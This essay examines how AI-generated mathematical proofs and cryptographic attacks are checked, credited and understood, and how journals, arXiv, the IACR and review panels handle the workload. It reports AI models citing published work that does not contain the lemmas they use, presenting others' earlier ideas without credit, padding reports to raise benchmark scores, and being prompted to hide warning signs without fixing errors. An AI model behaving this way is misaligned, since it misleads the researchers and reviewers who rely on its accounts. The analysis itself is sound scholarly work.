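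Checking false alarms can take a lot of time even when the reviewer is a strong model. *K2-Horizon* includes a test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues, or about 3.6 per paper. Nearly a third of the issues are claims that go beyond what the paper proves. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, compared with two to seven for other models. Even if it found every known issue, at least 11 of its 15 reports would match nothing on the list. Some of these may be real issues, but somebody has to check each report, and at 20 minutes each, 15 reports would take five hours. The test doesn't penalise extra reports, so a model can raise its score by reporting more issues, which gives the reader more to check.

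Some false alarms come from conventions that specialists leave unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* discusses a faulty proof by Google DeepMind's Aletheia system for a first-round First Proof problem. People who work on that problem assume, without saying so, that the groups involved are linear, meaning roughly that matrices can represent them. A reviewer that doesn't know this may report a missing assumption and overlook the real error, which is well hidden. The researchers therefore stated the convention for their reviewer, GPT-5.4, and removed a second proof that depended on the first. An ordinary user would have to know the field well to give a model this help.

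### Shared errors

A second reviewer can reduce both kinds of mistake, but only if that reviewer would notice what the first one missed. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 20% of false ones, and a proof has an even chance of being correct before review. The table shows the chance that it is correct after one or two reviewers accept it.

| Acceptances | Share of false proofs that get through | Chance that the proof is correct |
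|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 83% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 4% | 96% |
| Two, when the second misses 80% of the errors that the first missed | 16% | 86% |

In the last row, the second opinion adds very little. Two runs of the same model are probably closer to this case than to independence, because they have the same training and tend to accept the same arguments.

The *Pseudo-Formalization* paper tested repeated checking on the First Proof submissions. When GPT-5.5 read each proof as a whole, one run found 54% of the errors. A second run would have raised this to 79% if the runs had been independent, but further runs added almost nothing. When the proofs were split into parts, repeated checking raised the share only from 66% to 71%. Splitting the proofs therefore helped more than rereading them whole. On the 100 published papers, repeated runs by the weaker model did find more errors,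 so the effect of repetition depends on the task.

Models can also make the same mistake when they write proofs. Problem 3 in First Proof's second round concerns a weighted sum of random events that each happen with probability p, where the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p. UCLA Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which both relied on GPT-5.5 Pro, submitted separate proofs. Each proof depended on one lemma comparing the weighted sum with a simpler sum and another lemma about the simpler sum. Both proofs cited published work for these lemmas, but that work doesn't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to UCLA Moonshot's comparison lemma. ChatGPT's version of that lemma would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open.

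Someone who saw only these two proofs might have been reassured by their agreement. ProofCouncil used mainly the same model but took a different approach and passed, so systems that share a model don't always make the same error.

The same question came up in cryptography in July 2026, when two papers on unclonable encryption appeared within hours of each other. This kind of encryption uses quantum states to stop an attacker from turning one encrypted message into two that can both be read once the key is known. The papers were produced separately but with the same model, and they had the same core idea.

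Both papers may well contain this idea because the model tends to suggest it when asked about the problem. The match is therefore weaker evidence that the idea is natural and works than if two groups of people had reached it independently. It doesn't count against the idea, since a model can suggest a good idea twice, but if the idea has a flaw that the model doesn't detect, both papers probably contain it. Until somebody has checked the proofs in another way, the two papers are little more than one piece of evidence.

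Human experts share training too. They read the same textbooks, learn the same standard arguments and often know each other's opinions. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem survived for 11 years, so its readers must have shared a blind spot. The estimate that the Open Proof Corpus judges were wrong 5% of the time also assumes their mistakes were independent. If both judges tended to miss the same subtle errors, they would have agreed on those proofs and the true error rate would be higher than 5%.

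This is a good reason not to treat two human referees as fully independent. But two referees have worked on different things and made different mistakes before, whereas two copies of a model differ only through their instructions and chance. An editor can also choose referees from different fields. Users can similarly combine models from different companies, but these models have learned from much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap too.

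ProofCouncil, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, solved two more problems in the third round than GPT-6 Astra alone. This is consistent with the idea that combining different companies' models helps, but ProofCouncil also cost $1,888, about 52 times as much, and the extra computing may explain the whole difference. A cleaner test would give reviewers from two companies the same flawed proofs and count the errors that both miss. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors, both would miss about 9% if their misses were independent and 30% if they missed the same ones.

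## Novelty, credit and understanding: checks that correctness does not settle

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved, or made substantial progress on, ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The model had also formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000 in model use, or $200 each. At $150 an hour, $200 pays for 80 minutes of a specialist's time, and the paper is nearly 250 pages long.

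The $2,000 covers only the successes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, the computer scientist Senén Barro compares citing the figure to a lottery winner mentioning only the price of the winning ticket.

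Because the results came with Lean proofs, people argued mostly about whether the ideas were new, who deserved credit for them and whether anyone could understand them.

### Where the key ideas came from

One of the ten results concerns groups, which are sets with an operation like multiplication. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as anyone likes. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic, but Astra constructed one. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains what the proof took from earlier papers and what the model added:

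1. In 2016 Kun studied finite approximations to certain very rigid groups. He showed that after negligible changes each approximation splits into expanders, which are networks that are hard to cut apart.
2. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed that if a good approximation consists of a single expander, any group that commutes with the rigid one must have good finite approximations too.
3. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate expanders and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies.
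4. It then chose a commuting group that has no such approximations. This is a contradiction, so the larger group that contains both can't be sofic.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, saw an early version on 31 July and went through it with two colleagues. He then built a non-sofic group of his own to find out which parts mattered. He explains in *A torsion-free non-sofic group* (2026) that he kept Astra's main proposition and replaced the rest with a fairly standard argument, using only things he had known the day before he saw the proof. He concluded that the proposition was the key novelty. He thinks experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it but might not have thought of stating it.

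He posted his note on the evening of the announcement. Readers then told him about citations he had missed himself. Astra's proof uses a connection between two areas, and the missed citations included the first appearances of that connection, in 2004. He remarks that mathematicians can correct each other like this only when a paper has a named author with an email address.

In its manuscript, OpenAI named the 2016 and 2019 papers as the main inputs. But in its announcement, it said that all ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", a claim it withdrew on 3 August. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and he blamed its publicity.

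A more serious complaint concerned Astra's improvement to the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller says that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. He called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller's complaint was about credit, so the correctness of the results doesn't answer it.

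Whether anyone behaved badly is harder to judge. The mathematician Melanie Wood found uncredited precedents for ideas in OpenAI's proof about unit distances in May. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says that a human who knew those results and didn't credit them would be guilty of "professional malpractice". But a model may reproduce an idea from its training data, or rediscover it, without anybody at the company recognising it. In either case, the remedy is to find the earlier paper and cite it.

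### Why an empty search proves little

A result is new if no earlier paper contains it. An earlier paper with the same theorem disproves a claim of novelty, and anyone can open it and compare. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. The solutions turned out to be in the literature already, so nobody needed to debate whether they were new. Futurism's *Do the Math* concluded that the model had copied other people's work.

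A search that finds no precedent doesn't prove that a result is new, because the precedent may use different terminology or belong to a field the searcher doesn't know. Suppose 30% of a model's results have a precedent and a search finds 80% of the precedents that exist. If the search finds nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that a precedent exists. A second, independent search of the same quality would reduce that to under 2%, but repeating the first search wouldn't reduce it at all.

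Authors can at least say where they searched. A footnote in *A dual linear programming bound for sphere packing in dimension 36* (2026) gives the dates of the search and of a second check three days later, the kinds of result sought and the sources consulted. A sceptical reader can then check other sources without repeating the search. Models can also help authors search. Tao, speaking at an event covered by OpenAI (2026), described them as tireless at scanning known methods and connecting a problem to the right literature, so authors have less excuse for not searching.

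Finding earlier work does not settle how much credit it deserves, or how much praise is due to a new theorem proved with an old method. Another of the ten results is a new lower bound on how many arithmetic steps it takes to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Two people commenting on Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* objected that the proof applies techniques that specialists have known for decades. One of them added that the paper explains these techniques at length without proper credit, but still considered it non-trivial to make them work for the permanent. Aaronson asked why nobody had improved the bound in decades if the proof was so routine.

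Some questions of credit depend on records that outsiders can't see. Thom and a colleague had spent months using ChatGPT to work on matching expanders, apparently the same step that Astra's proof supplied. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could read them while it worked on the proof. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom considers the answer too broad and wants to know what it was based on, but he doesn't claim to have proof that the conversations were used. Tao, whom Willison (2026) quotes, fears that researchers now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions. If they stop, more precedents will be impossible to find through a literature search.

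### Reading a proof that is probably right

Another of the ten results concerns games in which a referee asks two separated players one question each and checks their answers. If the players' best chance of winning one game is 90%, their chance of winning all 100 games played independently is about 0.003%. But if the referee asks all 100 pairs of questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across the games, so it takes a proof to show that their chance still falls exponentially with the number of games. Ran Raz proved this long ago for ordinary players. For players who share an entangled quantum state, Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls, but his proof guaranteed only a rate much slower than exponential. Astra proved that the chance falls exponentially for these players too.

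Yuen had worked on the problem for years, so he was an ideal reader. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he presumes that the proof is correct, since it has a Lean version, and guesses that he could check the calculations in an afternoon. But he still didn't know why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else the techniques could prove.

He blames this partly on the writing. The paper has pages of routine setup, then introduces the decisive step, a transformation that lines up the players' quantum states, deep in Section 4 as if it were obvious. In a paper written by a person, this would make him suspect that the authors were hiding something. He also spent about an hour asking ChatGPT his questions, and was frustrated that its answers mixed the jargon of three fields.

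Human authors tend to write most about the steps they found hard, which shows readers where to slow down. When a deep step gets no more space than a trivial one, readers have to work out for themselves which is which. The referees in First Proof's second round also saw this in wrong proofs, so brief treatment of a hard step isn't a reliable sign of an error.

A proof can also be too hard to follow even for the person who posed the problem. *Even more on AI and math* describes a solution to an open problem that its author had published in 2015. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague from outside the specialism, sent him the solution, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in nearly an hour. It was more than seven pages long, and he couldn't see the intuition or keep all the notation in his head. Neither he nor O'Donnell found a mistake, even with a model's help, so he suspected that the proof was right. He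 then decided that proving the theorem himself would be easier than understanding the proof. His version takes two pages and proves slightly more. Knowing which answer to aim for helped, but the work took long enough that he fell behind on other things.

### Digestion

Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes a talk at Stanford in May 2026 in which Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. AI speeds up the first two, because whether a proof is correct has a definite answer. He called digestion "subjective and human-paced". It includes connecting the result to earlier work, explaining which tools are new and where else they might apply, and saying which methods work well on such problems. Human authors do much of this while writing a paper, so the profession rarely had to ask for it separately, but a model can produce the proof without doing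 it.

Tao asked his audience to imagine a theorem that machines have proved and verified, but on which no expert can give a talk or answer questions. People could cite it but would struggle to see what it means for their own problems. When such theorems arrive faster than people can absorb them, the result is called "proof indigestion". Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics and human understanding its real product.

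Machine-checked proofs can make the problem worse. David Bessis, a mathematician and writer, worries about formal proofs that nobody can read, because he thinks the value of mathematics lies in how it improves people's view of the world. In February 2026 an AI system wrote 200,000 lines of Lean to verify Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing balls in 8 and 24 dimensions. Viazovska had already published a proof that people understand, so the code added certainty without reducing understanding. The worry applies much more to a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, according to Novaknown, Claude produced and no person has read.

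Kontorovich uses "canonization" to mean making a piece of mathematics general, reusable and compatible with the rest of its field. Code that proves one theorem but can't be reused helps little in proving others, however certain that theorem is.

### The case for using theorems first and understanding them later

Many people who use a theorem only need it to be true. Someone designing a protocol that repeats a quantum game to reduce its error can cite Astra's theorem without knowing why the proof works, just as engineers use integrals whose derivations they have forgotten. On this view, waiting until people understand a proof would only delay useful results.

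But that theorem's history suggests that users also gain when people study the proof. If ε is the players' chance of losing one game under their best strategy, the theorem bounds their chance of winning all n games by e^(−cn), where c shrinks as ε does. In Astra's version c is proportional to ε¹³, but a researcher named Song soon improved this to ε³. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this makes c ten billion times larger and reduces the number of repetitions a protocol needs for the same guarantee by the same factor.

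By mid-October, Jain (2026) had proved the ε³ bound in a different way in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*. The paper also gives the kind of explanation that Yuen found missing, though for its own method. Raz's argument measures how much one player's view depends on the other player's question. Jain gives a quantum state for which this dependence is zero. If players could prepare that state using only their own questions, they would always win a game that entangled players can win at most about 85% of the time. The classical measure therefore misses something essential, which explains why the proof needs a new one.

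People have extended the non-sofic result as well. Fournier-Facio constructed a torsion-free example, meaning that repeatedly multiplying any element other than the identity by itself never gives the identity. Astra's family of examples can't have this property. Within a week of the announcement, Kun and Thom had a more robust construction. According to MathWorld, a later example by Sandhu and Thom began as an AI-generated argument, which Thom then reworked. These cases are evidence that people can understand AI proofs quickly, at least when the results are famous and specialists already know the ideas the proofs use.

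Models can do part of this work. According to its acknowledgments, *A conditional construction of a nonhyperlinear group and the centralizer problem* (2026) began with GPT 5.6 as an interactive assistant, and Astra later helped simplify the proof. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says that AI has helped him better understand ideas that interest him, and he considers such understanding the purpose of mathematics.

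OpenAI also had a model read the original reasoning behind the ten results and write a narrative of each. The chapter on packing balls in OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* includes a failed attempt. The proof required showing that a certain radius is at least about 0.32√d in d dimensions, but the first method reached only 0.28√d. According to the chapter, no refinement could have closed the gap, because the method measured the total size of a function's negative part and ignored where it lay. This explanation is useful to anyone who might try the same method. But Yuen found the chapter on his own problem "interesting but opaque", because it introduces the decisive idea with no account of where the idea came from.

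Some people hope that AI-written libraries will make formal mathematics easier to use. Tau Ceti is a Lean library in which people decide what to formalise, AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review it for qualities including reuse, generality, documentation and attribution. This addresses Kontorovich's concern about code that nobody can build on, but not Bessis's concern, because the project expressly leaves clarity and understanding to libraries that people curate, such as Mathlib.

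In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Elliot Glazer expects that powerful mathematics will always contain pieces that people can understand. The mathematician Daniel Litt agrees, but can imagine a future in which nobody bothers to understand them. That worry has some basis in how the profession rewards work. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, jokes that among mathematicians "expository work counts negative" and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. At the Stanford meeting, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested giving more prestige to books about insights that many solutions share, but Panidapu points out that no incentives for writing them exist yet.

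## Who should bear the cost of checking: what forums, journals and panels have tried

A wrong proof may cost its author a few dollars to produce, but editors, moderators and referees, many of them volunteers, have to reject it. Some venues have begun to shift part of that work back to authors.

### More papers, and slower rejections

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new work and editors screen papers without refereeing them. According to IACR board minutes (2025), the editors rejected half of the submissions in the latest round before 9 October 2025 because AI had produced them. These papers were also getting harder to recognise at a glance, so the editors needed more time. The minutes don't include totals, and the figure is more than a year old. It also doesn't show how many of the papers contained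 false results, because the editors rejected them for being AI-generated.

arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. Its rejection rate was low and stable for years but has climbed sharply since 2023, according to Singh (2025), who interviewed its founder, Paul Ginsparg. Most of the surge comes from people who had not submitted before. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the number of papers held back for a closer look has grown even faster than rejections. Journals have the same problem. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions one whose submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch.

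Moderators used to need only what Ginsparg calls "the one look approximation to peer review", because a hopeless paper usually looked hopeless. Now the abstract and even single paragraphs can seem reasonable, and the moderator has to follow the logic to see that steps are missing. Suppose a moderator skims 12 abstracts a day at two minutes each, which takes 24 minutes. If three of the papers now need half an hour of reading, the daily total rises to 108 minutes, more than four times as much. (The times are illustrative.)

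### Making authors answer for their papers

In 2026 arXiv introduced what it calls a one-strike rule. It suspends authors for a year if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they didn't check a model's output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the penalty and that authors can appeal. After the year, arXiv may still ask some authors to get their work through peer review first, typically three times.

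This rule is attractive because the evidence takes a minute to check and leaves little to argue about. It catches carelessness, but a paper with a false lemma and a perfect bibliography would not violate it. Invented references are also still rare. In a study cited by The Next Web, the share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 (about 0.4%) in early 2026.

Since May 2025, three IACR conferences, Crypto, Eurocrypt and TCC, have required authors who use substantial AI-generated content to add an appendix that names the tools, their versions and the prompts (Ivezic, 2026, *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*). The best argument for this policy is that without disclosure, a reader can't tell whether two people who confirmed an attack relied on the same model and could therefore share its errors.

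The policy is hard to enforce. At the October meeting, the IACR board concluded that AI use is increasingly difficult to detect, let alone prove, and that rules about the quality of papers are easier to enforce than rules about their origin. The policy also covers only formal submissions. In August, while experts were arguing over Simon's dihedral coset claim, Apon circulated a paper that listed "Mr. Claude, Mrs. GPT" as his co-authors, apparently as a joke. The paper didn't specify the model versions, so readers couldn't tell whether the other notes in circulation came from the same models.

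Disclosure also penalizes honest authors if readers use it as a filter, because authors who hide their use of AI keep their readers. The contributor to *Ethereum Cryptography and AI slop* who objected to filtering by authorship had used a model to help write the objection, and said so. This contributor would filter for "rigor, not provenance", and suggests asking the author a hard question to see whether they can answer it without the model. That seems a better test than guessing who wrote the text, and it takes much less time than reading a 20-page proof. But it takes an expert to think of the question, and an author who replies by email can still use the model.

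Another option is to require an endorser for newcomers. Singh calls for a deeper discussion about sending all first-time arXiv submissions through endorsers who can vouch for the reasoning, since arXiv has tended to accept an institutional email address as a credential and chatbots now advise people to use one. The IACR board also considered endorsement. Endorsers with a reputation to protect will presumably read a paper before vouching for it. But the requirement could shut out people without connections, and AI makes these people more likely to have something worth reading. Olejnik, who has no doctorate in the field, broke several published schemes, though he was working with a mathematician who could have vouched for him.

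Mathematicians have stated the principle most broadly in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which makes human authors alone responsible for correctness and complete citations, whatever tools they used. It asks them to make reviewing easier by disclosing those tools, giving precise references and supplying formal proofs where feasible. It also asks professional organisations to hold automated results to standards that fit the risks, such as a human description of the central argument, formal verification when appropriate and outside review before submission.

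The human description would be the most valuable of these for results like Astra's theorem on quantum games, where Yuen spent his own time working out why anybody would try the approach. The declaration would make that the author's job. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it and 4,445 people have signed it, but nobody has to follow it. Four months after the declaration appeared, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified.

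### Asking for a proof or a demonstration

In July, within hours of Anthropic's post about HAWK, people on the same NIST forum asked for rules. Qtonic Quantum reports that one participant warned that there would be more claims than people could reach agreement on, and pointed out that nobody has the resources to run their own verifier on every one. Others argued that AI-assisted attacks should come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target.

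One reason to have the author build a demonstration is that the author already understands the attack and can do this with less work than anyone else. One demonstration also serves every reader. For example, the human cryptographers behind the June attack on HAWK said openly that they had not yet tested their four assumptions by experiment. Saarinen then spent about two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts on a trial implementation, which led him to the faulty fourth assumption. If the cryptographers had done this first, other people would not have had to read an alarming paper.

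A demonstration also separates what somebody has shown from what they hope is true. The paper on telling McEliece's public keys from random data sketches a way to decrypt messages too, but its authors couldn't run the whole attack on the codes that McEliece uses, and they list the question among their open problems. Saarinen calls the decryption method a conjecture because he has found neither convincing evidence that it works nor clear evidence that it doesn't.

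Cryptography already had many proofs that referees didn't check. Saarinen says the full versions of some conference papers run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs that reviewers were not required to read. Members of the Crypto 2025 programme committee had also raised concerns about unreviewed proofs, and at an earlier IACR board meeting one director proposed publishing only the part of a paper that somebody has reviewed (IACR, 2025). Saarinen predicts that conferences which already ask for working code will also start to ask for machine-checkable proofs when the proof is a key contribution.

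The main objection is that some true results are hard to formalise and impossible to run. Saarinen himself says the Lean tools for a standard type of security proof in cryptography are still evolving. The seven-round AES attack would have qualified because its finders ran it on a miniature cipher, but a new quantum algorithm might not. Simon's would have needed thousands of qubits for even the smallest example, so it could have qualified only with a formal proof. Requiring one would probably have stopped Simon's claim, and Chen's as well, but it would also delay a correct attack of the same type until someone had formalised the background, and people would go on trusting a broken scheme in the meantime.

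For this reason, it makes more sense to use the requirement to decide which papers to read first than to decide which to consider at all. The IACR board discussed a separate channel for AI-generated papers. A queue sorted by evidence would be fairer, since it would treat an untested attack by a person the same as one by a model.

Software projects have tried this idea for longer. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. The Stack (2025) reported in October that about 20% of submissions to the bounty for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were AI slop. On a mailing list run by the security project Openwall, two or three of that year's 59 reports, or about 3% to 5%, were AI-generated time-wasters. Curl's share may be higher because it was paying for reports, though the two maintainers may also count slop differently.

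In August 2025, a speaker at Defcon, a leading hacking conference, presented 11 supposed flaws in part of the Linux kernel. Openwall's founder, Alexander Peslyak, said that none was a real security problem. The slides had severity scores and looked legitimate, but some of the scores didn't fit the categories the speaker had put them in. The conference had accepted the talk before any slides existed, which is normal, so other people had to check the claims.

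Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode recommends requiring a demonstration that runs and steps for reproducing the result, because invented findings "collapse under replication". Bounty programmes also use software to compare new reports with old ones before a person reads them. Cryptographic attacks that can be run are much like these security reports, but long proofs are less similar because there is nothing to run unless they are written in Lean. Even a working demonstration doesn't show that a flaw matters. Since about 2022, Linux's default settings have let only users with high privileges load programs into the part of the kernel that the speaker discussed, so even real flaws there would have exposed little.

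### Ten signs, eighteen years later

Apon wants a standard that the whole community can use to judge such claims, modelled on a list that Aaronson published in January 2008. Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, wanted to decide in ten minutes or less whether a proof of something famous was worth reading. A shared list would let a forum turn a paper down for a stated reason, and authors could apply it before submitting. Whether it would still work depends on the sign. These are eight of the ten:

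| Sign of a wrong proof | Does a fluent but false AI paper show it? |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, the usual typesetting system for mathematics | No, because models write TeX |
| It waxes poetic about practical or philosophical implications | Only if nobody tells the model to stop |
| It doesn't build on earlier work | Rarely, though a cited theorem may not exist |
| It wastes space on standard material | Often, but so do correct AI proofs |
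| By the end, the claim has shrunk to "seems to work" | Sometimes, or the conclusion never returns to the claim |
| The approach seems to prove something much stronger, perhaps false | Yes, if the argument has that flaw |
| It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Yes, if there is such a result |
| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | Often, but so do some correct AI proofs |

Aaronson thought the first test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. It is now useless because AI can produce TeX papers. Ginsparg watched his son get a complete one, with figures and references, from a few prompts in under five minutes.

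Warning signs in the argument itself have remained much more reliable. Aaronson gives the example of a claimed proof that a puzzle with conditions on three switches at a time takes exponential time to solve. If the argument works equally well with two switches at a time, it must be wrong, because that version has a fast algorithm. The same kind of test would have raised suspicion about one proof in First Proof's second round, because it relied on a lemma strong enough to imply a form of an open conjecture. Impossibility results make checking even easier. After spending four months proving one, Aaronson could reject papers that contradicted it without reading them. Gupte and colleagues' theorem could now let readers reject some future claims about the dihedral coset problem in the same way.

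Weak techniques are a less reliable warning than they used to be. Aaronson called this the slipperiest of his ten warning signs, but often the decisive one. He argued that if standard manipulations were enough to solve a famous problem, somebody would almost certainly have solved it already. That was a sensible inference when only people were trying, but models can try thousands of routine combinations that nobody had the patience for. Claude's attack on HAWK was correct, even though, according to Saarinen, it used mostly ingredients that HAWK's designers knew well.

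Authors can also use a published standard to learn what to hide. They can paste its list of warning signs into a prompt and have the model cut the grand claims, add citations and shorten the introduction without fixing the error. But they have to change the argument to remove a conflict with an impossibility theorem. If the community adopts such a list, it should therefore include only signs that authors can't remove without improving the mathematics.

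Aaronson said that a paper can fail several of his ten tests and be right, or pass them all and be wrong. One of his readers suggested waiting a week or two when a claim has had some publicity. Eight days would have been enough for Chen's paper and nine for Simon's, but waiting only works because somebody else reads the paper in the meantime. Aaronson dismissed the idea that everyone should write proofs a computer can check, comparing it to recommending seat belts when the patient is already bleeding in the emergency room. That objection was reasonable in 2008, but an author can now often get such a proof in hours.

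### Saying what has been checked

An author can also save readers time by telling them where to look. Michael Gardiner did this in a note on the dihedral coset claim, which Ivezic describes. Gardiner had help from AI but doesn't name the model.

Gardiner's note proposes a repair for a gap in Simon's probabilities. Two of Simon's bounds could fail in roughly one run in n, but only about one run in n reaches the final step. If n is 100, the bounds allow about 100 failures in 10,000 runs, and about 100 runs reach the final step. Those could be the same 100 runs, so the bounds guarantee nothing about the runs that get that far.

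Gardiner's note ends with two unusual sections. In "Who found what", he credits an earlier critical reading by someone else with finding the gap, Bernstein with one subsection, and Apon with a correction, having shown that a claim in the note was wrong. In "Verification status", he grades each part. He is most confident in Bernstein's arithmetic, because it is finite and a machine can check it. He grades his own main lemma and theorem lower: "Checked carefully, but not adversarially and not by a second person." He adds that if one constant in the setup is wrong, two whole sections fail.

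From this, a reader with two hours to spare would know to spend them on that constant and the main lemma. Ivezic wants every unrefereed note on an attack to end with the same two sections. This proposal probably takes the least work, since the author writes the list once and every reader benefits. Ragavan did something similar in his paper on unclonable encryption. He says that the model's agents found the solution in the sixth round of work and wrote the first draft, and that his Lean code covers the security proofs but not the efficiency claim.

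These statements depend on the author's honesty and judgement, and a model can write a modest-sounding one for a proof that nobody has read. They also cover only what the note contains. Gardiner's repair may be sound, but within a week Gupte and colleagues proved that Simon's algorithm didn't work anyway.

### A panel with two weeks' notice

Anthropic sent the results of its four papers on lattices to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers who assess reports of this kind, on 16 November 2026, before the papers came out. These members published their verdict on 30 November, the same day as the papers, so the public learned whether to worry without the wait that followed Chen's paper.

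The most alarming result was the quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. These lattices consist of k components of size n. For a fixed k, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Both standards use n = 256. If the logarithm were base 2 and the constant hidden in the O were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, about as many as the old attack on the small version of HAWK. If the constant were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. Somebody had to work out the actual cost, because the formula alone doesn't show whether the attack is practical.

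The panel did this, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The attack's advantage grows with n, but the standards reach higher security levels by raising k and keeping n fixed. The cryptographers used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the number of operations it needs, so their check was not independent of AI. But the margin is so large that an error by a factor of a trillion (about 2⁴⁰) wouldn't change the conclusion.

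Two weeks were therefore enough to settle what users should do. CIRG advises them to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. This advice would hold even if the theorem about the attack turned out to be false.

The panel expects people to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Its verdict was not a substitute for having independent mathematicians check the proofs. The panel also relied on Anthropic's word that the company had found no better attack on lattices without the special structure. CIRG counts that failure as meaningful evidence that such lattices are secure, but the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search was.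 CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

This arrangement works only if the company agrees to wait and gives the right people access. Even then, one panel taking two weeks per assessment would need almost 28 years to assess OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so the arrangement suits only the few claims that might require software changes worldwide.

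A few days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they gave outsiders nothing to check. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the US government, were withholding their methods, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected schemes, so readers could not tell from the statement whether a rumour that RSA, a much older public-key scheme, was broken was true.

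If one of the new attacks can be run, the companies could prove it without publishing the method by recovering a key that an outsider generated. But attackers would then know which scheme to study.
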